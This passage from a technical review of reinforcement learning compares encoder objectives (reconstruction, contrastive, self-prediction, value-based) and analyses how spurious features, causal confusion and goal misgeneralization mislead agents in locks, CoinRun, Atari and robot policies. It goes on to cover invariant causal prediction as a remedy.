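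Misra and colleagues stress that their example is a worst case and doesn't show that autoencoders fail in practice.

### Recognising which images belong together

Contrastive learning replaces reconstruction with a matching task. The encoder receives an image x, a partner x⁺ and a batch of other images, and training minimises

−log [ exp(s(f(x), f(x⁺))) / Σⱼ exp(s(f(x), f(xⱼ))) ],

where s scores the similarity of two codes and the sum runs over the partner and the other images. In CURL, an influential method from 2020, the partner is another random crop of the same image. Others use an image from a later time step.

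The choice of partner determines what the code must keep. When both views come from one image, the code only has to distinguish that image from the others in the batch. Suppose both views of a lock observation contain all 23 bits, and the batch holds 511 other observations. The 20 coin flips are almost always enough to identify the right partner, since another observation shares them in only about one batch in 2,000. The code can therefore discard the state with almost no increase in the loss, much as in the autoencoder example.

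When each observation is paired with the one from the next time step, coin flips that are redrawn at every step don't help to identify the pair. The encoder has to keep what persists or changes predictably, including the state. It also keeps a slowly moving background such as the ducks, as happens in HOMER's similar task of telling real transitions from fake ones.

Hauri and Zenke also object that contrastive methods often need large batches. These methods are still used, for example in TWISTER (2025), a world model that *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses alongside DreamerV3.

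### Predicting the next code

Self-prediction needs neither a reconstruction network nor a batch of other images. It trains an encoder f and a predictor g to minimise

‖ g(f(xₜ), aₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁) ‖².

SPR, TD-MPC, EfficientZero and joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) all use versions of this loss. Noise drawn anew at each step cannot improve the prediction, so the loss does not push the encoder to keep it. But the encoder also produces the target, so it can minimize the loss by mapping every observation to the same code, as can happen in bisimulation without a reward.

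A two-state example shows how training reaches this useless solution. Suppose the environment stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches, and the code is w in one state and −w in the other. The average next code is 0.8 times the current one, so the best predictor multiplies by 0.8 and has an expected squared error of 0.36w². Halving w cuts this error to a quarter without improving the prediction relative to the size of the code. Ordinary gradient descent therefore shrinks w towards zero.

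The usual remedy is a stopped gradient, which treats the target f(xₜ₊₁) as a fixed number when calculating how to change the encoder. If the predictor multiplies by p, the gradient for w is then

2p(p − 0.8)w.

The gradient is zero at p = 0.8, so the code stops shrinking. If the predictor lags behind at p = 0.9, the gradient is positive and the code shrinks again. At p = 0.5, the code grows.

In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove that, for linear encoders, the lengths of the features and the angles between them stay constant during training if the gradient is stopped and the predictor is always optimal for the current encoder, so features that start out different can't merge. The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps, and they saw partial collapse with realistic ones. Hauri and Zenke apply the result by giving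 their predictor a higher learning rate than the encoder.

Many agents instead take the target from a slow copy of the encoder. After each update, the copy's weights become τ times their old value plus 1 − τ times the encoder's, with τ close to 1. Ni and colleagues extend the theorem to such copies, to predictors that receive the action, and to encoders that read a fixed window of history, but still only for linear models. They also measured collapse in neural networks. On four simulated bodies, letting the gradient flow into the target reduced the number of independent dimensions in a 50-number code and lowered the reward. On 20 grid-world tasks, slow copies preserved the dimensions, while stopping the gradient without using a slow copy lost some of them.

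### Which features self-prediction finds

Avoiding collapse does not ensure that the code is informative. Tang and colleagues also analyse linear self-prediction when all states are equally common and transitions are symmetric, meaning that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back. They show that training then moves the features towards the eigenvectors of the transition matrix with the largest eigenvalues. In this setting, an eigenvector is a feature whose expected next value is its current value multiplied by the eigenvalue. Training therefore favours the features that are easiest to predict.

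A fresh coin flip has an eigenvalue of 0, because its current value doesn't help predict the next. A background object that keeps its state with probability 0.9 has an eigenvalue of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Self-prediction should therefore discard the lock's noise but keep the ducks, and it may keep them rather than a task variable that changes faster. Self-prediction succeeded in the isolated test by Luo and colleagues, which fits this account because the noise there was independent from step to step.

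Every transition matrix has an eigenvalue of 1, as *R2R2* (2026) points out, because a feature with the same value in every state predicts itself perfectly. The corresponding eigenvector, this constant feature, is useless for distinguishing states. In the two-state example, a one-number code can drift towards it without shrinking, and the theorem does not rule this out. If the code has two numbers, one can become constant while the other still distinguishes the states.

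The symmetry assumption excludes most tasks with irreversible steps, including the lock. Tang and colleagues give a three-state environment with asymmetric transitions in which training barely improves on the initial features. They solve this example by adding a second encoder that learns by predicting backwards in time. On 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments, the two-way method did about as well overall as forward prediction, with large gains on some tasks and losses on others.

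Random dynamics cause a different loss of information. With a squared error, the best prediction is the average next code. Suppose three states have the codes −1, 0 and 1. An action that always leads to the middle state has the same best prediction as one that leads to either end with equal probability, because both average to 0. Ni and colleagues prove that training with stopped gradients can find codes that predict this average. This is a weaker condition than bisimulation, which requires predicting the whole distribution.

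A further way to prevent collapse is to penalise redundancy directly. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation, across a batch, between number i of the predicted code and number j of the target. The loss is then

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

The first sum favours accurate predictions, and the second favours features that differ from each other. A constant feature correlates with nothing, so the first sum penalises it. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) replaces DreamerV3's image reconstruction with this loss, comparing the model's state with an encoding of the current image.

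### Learning from reward alone

An agent can also train its encoder only through the value function. If x̃ is a randomly shifted copy of an image, a typical loss is

( Q(f(x̃ₜ), aₜ) − rₜ − γ Q̄(f̄(x̃ₜ₊₁), a′) )²,

where a′ is the policy's next action and the bars mark slow copies. DrQ-v2 is a well-known agent of this type. The encoder has to keep whatever changes the action values, including a traffic light, and may discard the rest. As with bisimulation metrics, the code can collapse if the agent never finds a reward.

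Random shifts multiply the training images and teach the network that a small movement of the whole picture doesn't matter. Echchahed and Castro note that such augmentation makes learning more efficient but doesn't learn a representation by itself. Shifting the picture moves the walker and the ducks together, so it can't teach the network that the ducks are irrelevant.

MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and Atari games, also relies on task signals. It trains a latent model to predict rewards and values over several steps, but doesn't require the predicted latent state to match the code of the next image. Ni and colleagues classify its encoder as one that preserves rewards and optimal action values but isn't guaranteed to produce a self-predictive code.

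### Comparisons that change only the loss

New world models are usually compared with DreamerV3. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes it as performing strongly on Atari games, the DeepMind Control Suite and Minecraft. But DreamerV3 combines many design choices, so its scores do not show how much reconstruction contributes.

Hauri and Zenke tested this on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They removed the reconstruction loss and trained a predictor of the next image's embedding with a stopped gradient. The Crafter score gives extra weight to achievements that an agent rarely unlocks. These are the results after one million steps:

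| Agent | What trains the representation | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Reconstruction, reward, KL | 14.5% |
| DreamerV3 without reconstruction | Reward, KL | 3.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP | Self-prediction, reward, KL | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward not used for the encoder | Self-prediction, KL | 12.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP without KL | Self-prediction, reward | 6.3% |
| MuDreamer | Predicting actions and values | 7.3% |
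| DreamerPro | Matching augmented views to clusters | 4.7% |

Reward prediction alone is too weak a signal here, and self-prediction can replace reconstruction. The difference between 16.2% and 14.5% is within the variation between runs, and DreamerV3 had a higher average total reward, at 11.7 compared with 9.8. The scores for DreamerV3 and DreamerPro are older published figures, not new runs. Another published variant of DreamerV3, which changes how the agent reuses past experience, reached 19.4%, so the loss is not the only thing that limits these agents' performance.

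Bredis and colleagues compared their agent, NE-Dreamer, with DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro on four DeepMind Lab navigation tasks that require memory. NE-Dreamer uses a transformer, trained with the redundancy loss, to predict the next image's embedding from the history. All four agents had 12 million parameters and trained for 50 million steps, with five runs each. NE-Dreamer earned substantially more reward than the others on every task.

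NE-Dreamer lost nearly all of its advantage when the same network had to match the current embedding instead of the next one. Removing the transformer also hurt performance badly, so the agent needs both the transformer's memory and the next-embedding target. The researchers also trained a separate network to reconstruct images from the agents' codes, to see what the codes contained. With DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, objects relevant to the task sometimes faded from one reconstruction to the next although the scene had not changed. NE-Dreamer's codes retained such objects more consistently.

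On 20 Control Suite tasks, with one million steps, NE-Dreamer only matched the others. Scores on these tasks are already near the maximum, so the benchmark can no longer show which of several good losses is better. Bredis and colleagues leave open whether prediction can replace reconstruction when a task depends on fine visual detail.

Ni and colleagues compared three kinds of representation using the same reinforcement learner, on tasks without image observations. When they added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated bodies, an encoder that predicted whole observations deteriorated much faster than one that predicted its own next code. An encoder trained only on values did worse than both, which surprised the researchers because that encoder never has to predict the noise. On grid-world tasks with sparse rewards and clean observations, predicting the observation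 worked best, followed by self-prediction and then values alone. They recommend self-prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction when rewards are sparse.

Few other comparisons isolate the loss so well. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares reconstruction with two alternatives inside Dreamer, but notes that its versions also differ in other components.

### High reward from an inaccurate model

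A world model can support a good policy without predicting well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns without reward and then plans. They started each model from a real situation, gave it a recorded sequence of actions, and had it predict later latent codes without further images. They measured latent rollout consistency, the share of variation in the true later codes that these predictions explain.

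For CartPole, where the agent must swing up and balance a pole on a cart, the results include:

| Model | Input | Consistency after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95% | 82% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97% | 83% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocities | 80% | 5% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100% | 100% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel | One image and true velocities | 99% | 94% | 195 |

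TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward whether its 30-step predictions were fairly accurate or nearly worthless. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2's policy and value networks compensate for the faulty model. Swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps, so LeWorldModel, which has no such networks and depends on planning, failed even when its 30-step predictions were accurate.

With ordinary images and no velocities supplied, consistency after 10 steps was 64% for DreamerV3, 30% for TD-MPC2 and 97% for LeWorldModel. Separate networks could read positions from the codes accurately, but velocities less accurately. Supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2 to 81% but didn't help DreamerV3.

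LeWorldModel also failed in some tests where no information was missing. The researchers passed the true state through fixed, invertible neural-network layers, which scramble the numbers without losing information. LeWorldModel solved CartPole with one such layer but failed with two or three. This suggests that the loss may not lead training to a usable representation even when the observation determines the state completely.

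The tests covered only three simple, deterministic tasks and used actions from a random policy, which may lead to situations that a trained agent seldom visits. They still show that reward is a poor measure of whether an agent has learned the latent dynamics.

### World models trained on video

Models trained on large video collections use the same two main losses. Video generators predict pixels, while V-JEPA 2 (2025) predicts learned features of the video and then uses them for robot planning. Motamed and colleagues, cited by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, found that very realistic generated videos still violate basic physical principles. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also note that studies of physical knowledge in V-JEPA models have mostly examined the features, not whether the models predict the consequences of actions over many steps.

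### What the theory covers

For some of these losses, theory guarantees that the right code is good enough. Contrastive losses, for example, can learn the features described in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, in which action values are linear. HOMER's contrastive task has a full guarantee in Block MDPs, but the guarantee is for an algorithm that also controls exploration. The self-prediction theorems of Tang and colleagues and Ni and colleagues concern linear models trained on a fixed distribution of data, and do not establish that an encoder and a policy trained together will converge. The self-predictive version of O2L has a guarantee during exploration, but its bound is far too large to be useful in practice.

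None of these results covers DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 or NE-Dreamer as people train them in practice. A better loss also doesn't, by itself, bring the agent to new states. An agent that explores only through randomness in its actions still needs about two million episodes on average to get its first reward in the 20-level lock, however good its encoder is. BYOL-Explore, a self-predictive agent from 2022, addresses this by using its prediction error as an extra reward.

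## How spurious features mislead a policy

An agent can explore thoroughly, earn full reward and still depend on a feature of the image that will later mislead it. The guarantees in the previous sections cover only observations from the training environment, so they can hold even when the agent recognises states by a feature that works only there.

A distractor, such as the lock's coin flips, slows learning by wasting samples and network capacity, but with enough further data from the same environment an agent can learn to ignore it. A spurious feature predicts the state, the best action or the reward in training, but stops doing so when conditions change. Relying on it may even speed up learning, and further data from the same environment won't correct this reliance because the feature still predicts well there. Ducks in the background are a distractor if they swim about independently of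 the walker, but they become a spurious feature in recordings of a walker who usually turned towards them.

### A lock with a coloured background

Suppose a combination lock has ten levels, each with two good states, A and B. Action 1 is safe only in A and action 2 only in B, and a wrong action ends the episode without reward. After a safe action the environment moves to A or B at random, so the agent can't memorise a sequence of actions. Each image contains a small symbol, a circle in A and a square in B. During training, the background is always blue in A and red in B.

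A decoder that reads only the background colour identifies every state correctly in this environment, and a policy that uses it opens the lock every time. Now suppose the symbols still mark the states but the colours sometimes don't match. The policy needs ten correct readings in a row. If each image has the matching colour with probability p, independently of the others, the policy succeeds with probability p^10.

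| Images with the matching colour | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 50% (random colour) | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,024 |

When the colours are random, the policy does no better than chance, while an agent that uses the symbol still succeeds every time.

The policy's success rate also depends on when the mismatches occur. If the colour is wrong throughout one episode in 20 and right throughout the rest, 95% of images still match, but the policy succeeds in 95% of episodes instead of 60%.

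### Why a decoding guarantee allows the colour decoder

A guarantee for a Block MDP bounds the decoder's error on observations that the training environment produces. The colour decoder and the symbol decoder agree on all of these observations, so both have zero error. In training, no state produces a blue image with a square, so that image belongs to no block, and neither the assumptions nor the data determine its correct label.

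The training objectives from earlier sections can't distinguish the two decoders either, because their losses depend on the decoder's outputs on training data, and both decoders give the same outputs. This includes reconstruction, since one bit is enough to redraw both the symbol and the colour. Methods that discard whatever the agent can't control aren't reliable either, because when the agent's actions determine the state, they also determine a colour that always matches it.

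The choice therefore depends on which feature the training algorithm finds first. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that networks tend to learn simple patterns with large variation first. That would favour a background that fills the image over a symbol that covers a few pixels.

A few exceptions in training may not stop a learner from relying on a spurious feature. Suppose the colour is wrong in 1% of training images. The colour decoder then has an error of 1%, so it satisfies any guarantee that allows a 1% error. If the colours later become random, its error rises to 50%. A learner that rejects any decoder contradicted by a labelled example has a 95% chance of discarding the colour decoder within about 300 examples, but a neural network trained only to achieve a low average error may keep it.

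### Too few training environments

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a naturally occurring spurious feature in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns reward for moving horizontally through a level. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Maps of the pixels that most affected the agents' decisions highlighted the timer, which correlates with progress because the game is deterministic. Agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target reward of 5,000 in training.

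When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The maps also highlighted clouds and textures, which scroll backwards as the character advances, so the timer was probably not the only feature that misled the agents.

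To study the effect separately from differences in the levels themselves, Song and colleagues kept the latent dynamics fixed and changed only the observations:

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here f(s) looks the same in every level, g_θ(s) depends on the level θ, and h combines them into one observation. Suppose the state is a single number s and the best action is ks. The observation consists of two numbers, o₁ = s and o₂ = cs, where c is 1 in some levels and −1 in others. If the agent trains on one level with c = 1, the policy

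a = k(αo₁ + (1 − α)o₂)

is optimal for every α. In a level with c = −1, the same policy chooses k(2α − 1)s. This is correct for α = 1, but it is always zero for α = ½ and exactly the wrong way round for α = 0. Nothing in the training level favours one value of α over another.

Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step linear problem, gradient descent from a random start leaves some weight on the level-specific part of the observation, so the policy does worse on new levels. In longer linear problems, the performance gap between training levels and new ones grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific dimensions. Adding linear layers narrowed the gap, although the extra layers don't change which policies the network can represent.

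Larger networks were also less prone to memorising levels in one test with images. Three convolutional networks saw only the level-specific part of each observation, so they could succeed only by memorising. The smallest network memorised 30 levels but not 50, the next memorised two but not five, and the largest couldn't memorise even two. On new levels of ordinary tasks, the smallest network did worst and the largest did best. The sizes ranged only from 600,000 to 823,000 parameters and the architectures differed too, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

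### Features caused by past actions

A feature can become misleading when a different policy takes control, even if the environment stays the same. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions per second and brakes for three seconds once a minute. The driver then repeats the previous action in 598 of every 600 decisions. A policy that copies the previous action would match 99.7% of the recorded decisions, but if it started driving with the brake off, it would never brake.

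de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that imitates the driver from images can learn to brake only when the light is on. With the dashboard covered, the network has to look at the road, so it drives better with less information.

They tested this by training pairs of networks on the same expert demonstrations, with the previous action visible to only one network in each pair. In the Atari games, they drew this action on the screen as a small number. The networks that couldn't see it approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that could needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better but earned less reward.

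de Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving simulator. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better). On the road, it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the number of collisions varied widely.

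A feature can correlate strongly with an expert's action without influencing it. In a task of driving a car up a hill, the two variables that determine the expert's action have mutual information of 0.38 and 0.71 bits with it. The previous action has 0.65 bits, although it has no influence on the expert. De Haan and colleagues therefore use further queries to the expert, or rewards from trial runs, to find out which features influence the expert.

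Frame-stacking can mislead a policy because the frames that reveal velocity can also reveal the agent's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread when agents imitate from histories. Reinforcement learning from the agent's own experience is less vulnerable because a policy that never brakes, for example, loses reward during training, a correction that recordings don't provide. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that causally confused agents have a low loss on the recordings but perform poorly once they act.

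### A proxy that coincides with the goal

A feature can also mislead an agent about what earns the reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the far left, and the only reward is for collecting a coin at the far right. An agent that learns to go to the far right therefore earns the same reward as one that learns to collect the coin.

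In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They collected it somewhat more often than a policy for which the coin is invisible, so the coin may have slightly influenced their behavior.

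The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave high values to images near the end of the level. Across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to these values. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

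Other tasks produced different proxies:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward doesn't determine whether colour or shape should count.
- An agent that earned reward for opening chests trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

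More varied training reduced these errors, but the amount of variation needed differed greatly. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) separately found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the maze, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear across a fairly large region. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents that learn through reinforcement learning when to use a tool, and whose prompts contain superficial cues that predict whether they need it. The agents largely stopped relying on these cues when the correlation between the cues and the need for the tool fell below about 80%.

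A guarantee of nearly optimal reward doesn't rule out a policy that pursues a proxy either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that maximising average reward is vulnerable to this failure when situations that separate the proxy from the goal are rare enough. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one training level in 200, and the agent always misses it there. The agent loses only 0.5% of the possible reward, so a guarantee of coming within 1% of the best policy still holds. If the coin is away from the end in every deployment level, the same policy earns no reward.

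### Misreading the state or pursuing the wrong goal

In the coloured lock, the agent misreads the state and takes an action that would be right in the other state, which ends the episode. In CoinRun, the agent reads enough of the state to jump over obstacles and reach the end of the level, but it pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a failure of capability and consider it potentially more dangerous, since a capable agent can reach far worse states than an incompetent one.

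Their formal test compares two explanations of a path through a grid. Either the policy is heading for some square, with every accessible square equally likely to be its goal, or it follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is directly in front of it. They constructed example paths and calculated how probable each explanation was. The probability of goal-directed behaviour was 99.99% for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position and 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

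Behaviour alone can't always show which part of the network causes the mistake. An encoder trained on CoinRun's reward could discard the coin because its position is predictable from the rest of the level. The encoder could also represent the coin accurately while the policy doesn't use it. Either explanation would account for the critic's lack of response to the coin, but a better encoder would help only in the first case.

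*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) finds that misleading visual cues consistently enter the early layers of the robot policy networks it studies. The networks differ in how far their later layers use the written instruction to correct for these cues.

### Atari agents in altered games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on altered versions of Atari games, most of them simplified. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its position predicts the ball's. The altered version keeps the opponent still while the ball travels towards the agent, which should make no difference to a player who watches the ball.

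The table gives average scores for PPO and IMPALA, two standard deep learning methods, after excluding the best and worst quarters of results. None of the agents had trained on the altered games.

| Change | PPO: original | PPO: altered | IMPALA: original | IMPALA: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent sometimes stands still | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
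| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |

About 130 people, each assigned to one of 15 games, practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. Average human scores rose in 13 of the games. Scores fell most in Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers had changed the maze.

The four changes in the table don't all test the same thing. Pong is the clearest case of a spurious feature, because the opponent's position was informative in training but not after the change. The colours in Boxing and Breakout never varied in training, so those agents may simply have failed on unfamiliar images. In Kangaroo, punching enemies earns points, so removing them also removes a source of reward. The researchers observe that agents in this game prioritise killing enemies over reaching the young kangaroo. A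 score of zero is consistent with having learned that preference, but it could also mean that the agent never learned the route to the young kangaroo.

Some agents in the study received the positions and types of objects instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected them, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance. Since these agents didn't have to decode an image, these failures must come largely from how their policies used the state.

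*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) rebuilds many Atari games so that researchers can edit their rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the original games performed worse under most modifications, including ones that simplified the game. The researchers caution that some modifications change the objective or the best policy, so a lower score doesn't always mean the agent learned a shortcut.

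### Robot policies that ignore the instruction

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn mostly by imitating demonstrations, often from datasets that different laboratories recorded. Xing and colleagues asked three such policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, but all three consistently tried to pick up a coke can. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different datasets, so a policy could predict the task from the scene's appearance.

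Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly such a division links irrelevant features to the task. Suppose two equally large collections have no tasks or camera viewpoints in common, and task and viewpoint are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals which collection an image comes from, and so provides one bit of information about the task. Dividing this by the average entropy of task and viewpoint gives

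4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of task and viewpoint within each collection. With one task and one viewpoint per collection, C is zero and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the result is ⅓. The viewpoint still provides one bit, but this only narrows eight tasks to four, so the policy has to use the instruction as well.

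A test on a real robot arm supports this account. The researchers fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the task associated with the viewpoint instead of the one it was given. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and human raters no longer saw the shortcut. These tests show that the mechanism can operate, but they don't identify which correlations the policies learned from the full collections.

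Other studies find the same weakness in different forms. *LangForce* (2026) attributes it to training data in which the scene almost determines the goal, so the policy gains little from using the instruction. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranged familiar positions and colours and found policies that, for instance, grasped the top object whatever the instruction. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method designed to reduce such shortcuts averaged 69.1% success on a benchmark of visual changes, 11.4 percentage points above the best alternative.

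Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, describe a robot that may close its gripper on nothing and then lift, as if closing the gripper were evidence that it had grasped something. They note that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise task success without removing such shortcuts. More varied demonstrations can even make a policy generalize worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in a simulated dataset from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint, the policy's success with new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

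## When training in several environments removes spurious features

Training in several environments exposes a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the outcome differs between environments. A feature that causes the outcome should keep the same relation to it in all of them, and a learner can test for that.

The test comes from *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015). Let Y be the outcome and S a set of candidate features. If S contains all the direct causes of Y, the distribution of Y given S stays the same when other variables change, as long as nothing interferes with how Y arises and no hidden variable influences Y. Invariant causal prediction checks every set S for this property and keeps only the features that belong to every set that passes. The learner has to know which environment each data point came from, but not what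 differs between the environments.

### The coloured lock in two environments

In the ten-level lock, a circle marks state A and a square marks state B. Suppose the two states are equally common in both training environments, but the background colour matches the state in 95% of the first environment's images and 60% of the second's.

| The image shows | Chance of state A, first environment | Chance of state A, second environment |
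|---|---|---|
| A circle | 100% | 100% |
| A blue background | 95% | 60% |
| A red background | 5% | 40% |

The test rejects colour because its meaning changes between environments. Fifty blue images from each environment are enough to detect the change, since the expected gap of 35 percentage points is about 4.6 standard errors. A learner that pooled the data would find only that colour matches 77.5% of the time, with no sign that the rate differs between environments.

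Suppose instead that the rate is 95% in both environments. Blue then means A with the same probability in each, so colour passes the comparison between environments however many images the learner collects. The symbol is still more accurate, but the comparison no longer helps the learner find it. If the colour always matches, accuracy doesn't distinguish the two features either.

The full procedure is more cautious than this test of a single feature, because it returns only the features that belong to every set that passes. If A makes up 50% of images in both environments, the empty set passes and the procedure returns nothing, even when the rates are 95% and 60%. It needs environments that also differ in how often A occurs. If A makes up 50% of images in the first and 70% in the second, the empty set fails. A blue image then shows A with probability 95% in the first and 78% in the second,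 so color alone fails too, and only the sets that include the symbol pass.

### A family of Block MDPs

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) brought this method to reinforcement learning. Its setting is a family of environments that share the same latent states, actions, latent dynamics and rewards. Each environment e has its own emission distribution q_e(x | s), and two environments can produce the same image only from the same latent state. The agent trains in a few of these environments and has to act well in all of them.

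The main theorem further assumes that the observation is a list of variables, some of which make up the latent state, and that the next values of all the variables are independent of each other given the current observation. It also assumes that each environment results from an intervention on one variable. That variable cannot be a causal ancestor of the reward, because the environments would then no longer share their latent dynamics.

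The reward's ancestors are the variables that influence it, the variables that influence those one step earlier, and so on. By the theorem, keeping only these variables, and all of them, gives a bisimulation in every environment of the family. The reward and the ancestors' next values depend only on the ancestors, because any variable that influenced them would also be an ancestor. Interventions on other variables don't change these relations. Keeping only the direct causes of the reward would not be enough. In CartPole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the agent also needs their velocities to predict future rewards.

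The first algorithm works backwards from the reward to find its causal ancestors. It runs invariant causal prediction with the reward as the outcome, then with each newly found feature as the outcome, until it finds no new features. It handles only linear relationships, and the number of feature sets to test grows exponentially with the number of features. With 23 features there are 8.4 million sets, and searching over the pixels of an image is infeasible.

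The theorem and the search can also conflict. If the environments differ only outside the reward's ancestors and the agent behaves the same way in each, the reward has the same distribution everywhere. The empty set then passes the search's test, as it did in the lock. Different starting states or policies could make the reward's distribution vary without changing the dynamics. In Zhang and colleagues' linear experiment, the training environments changed the noise in all three variables, including the two that the algorithm should keep.

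The method for images trains two encoders, one for the shared state and one for environment-specific information. Together the two codes must predict the next image, and the shared code must also predict the reward. A classifier learns to identify the environment from the shared code, while the shared encoder learns to prevent this. But if a state is more common in one environment than in another, a correct code for the state helps the classifier, so training penalises it, even though the linear method needs this kind of variation between environments.

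### Results and finite data

In the linear experiment, the selected features gave zero error in new environments, while the error of ordinary regression grew without limit as the spurious variable moved further from its training values. Trained on images of a running cheetah with two background colours, the second method predicted better on new colours than a model trained on one environment or on pooled data. When the method was used to imitate an expert, its error still rose with new camera angles, but more slowly than the baselines' error.

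The most demanding test added a spurious copy of one state variable to a pole swing-up task. The copy was multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test environment. The true variable also contained noise, which made the copy the cleaner signal. The method still lost much less reward in the test environment than SAC trained on pooled data. These experiments were all small, and the researchers knew what to vary, so the results support the principle more than its use on uncontrolled data.

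Zhang and colleagues also tried invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation on which the same final predictor is best in every environment. In practice a penalty replaces this strict condition, and they found it very sensitive to tuning. Some of the difficulty is statistical. If colour matched in 95% of images in one environment and 94% in the other, it would take about 22,000 blue images from each to separate the two rates by 4.6 standard errors, compared with 50 in the earlier example. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) studies the same problem in simulated data, where the spurious feature looks more invariant as the two training environments become more alike. A penalty that is too light leaves colour in the representation, while one that is too heavy may lead to a constant code, which is perfectly invariant but carries no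 information.

### What each remedy requires someone to know

| Remedy | Knowledge or access required |
|---|---|
| Invariance across environments | Environment labels, and environments that vary the spurious feature |
| Data augmentation | Changes to the image that never change the right action |
| Randomised simulation | A simulator that can vary the feature independently of the state |
| Interventions by the agent | A way to change the feature without interfering with the outcome itself |
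| Queries to an expert | Someone who can show the right action where the feature misleads |
| Object masks | Which objects matter, and a model that can find them |

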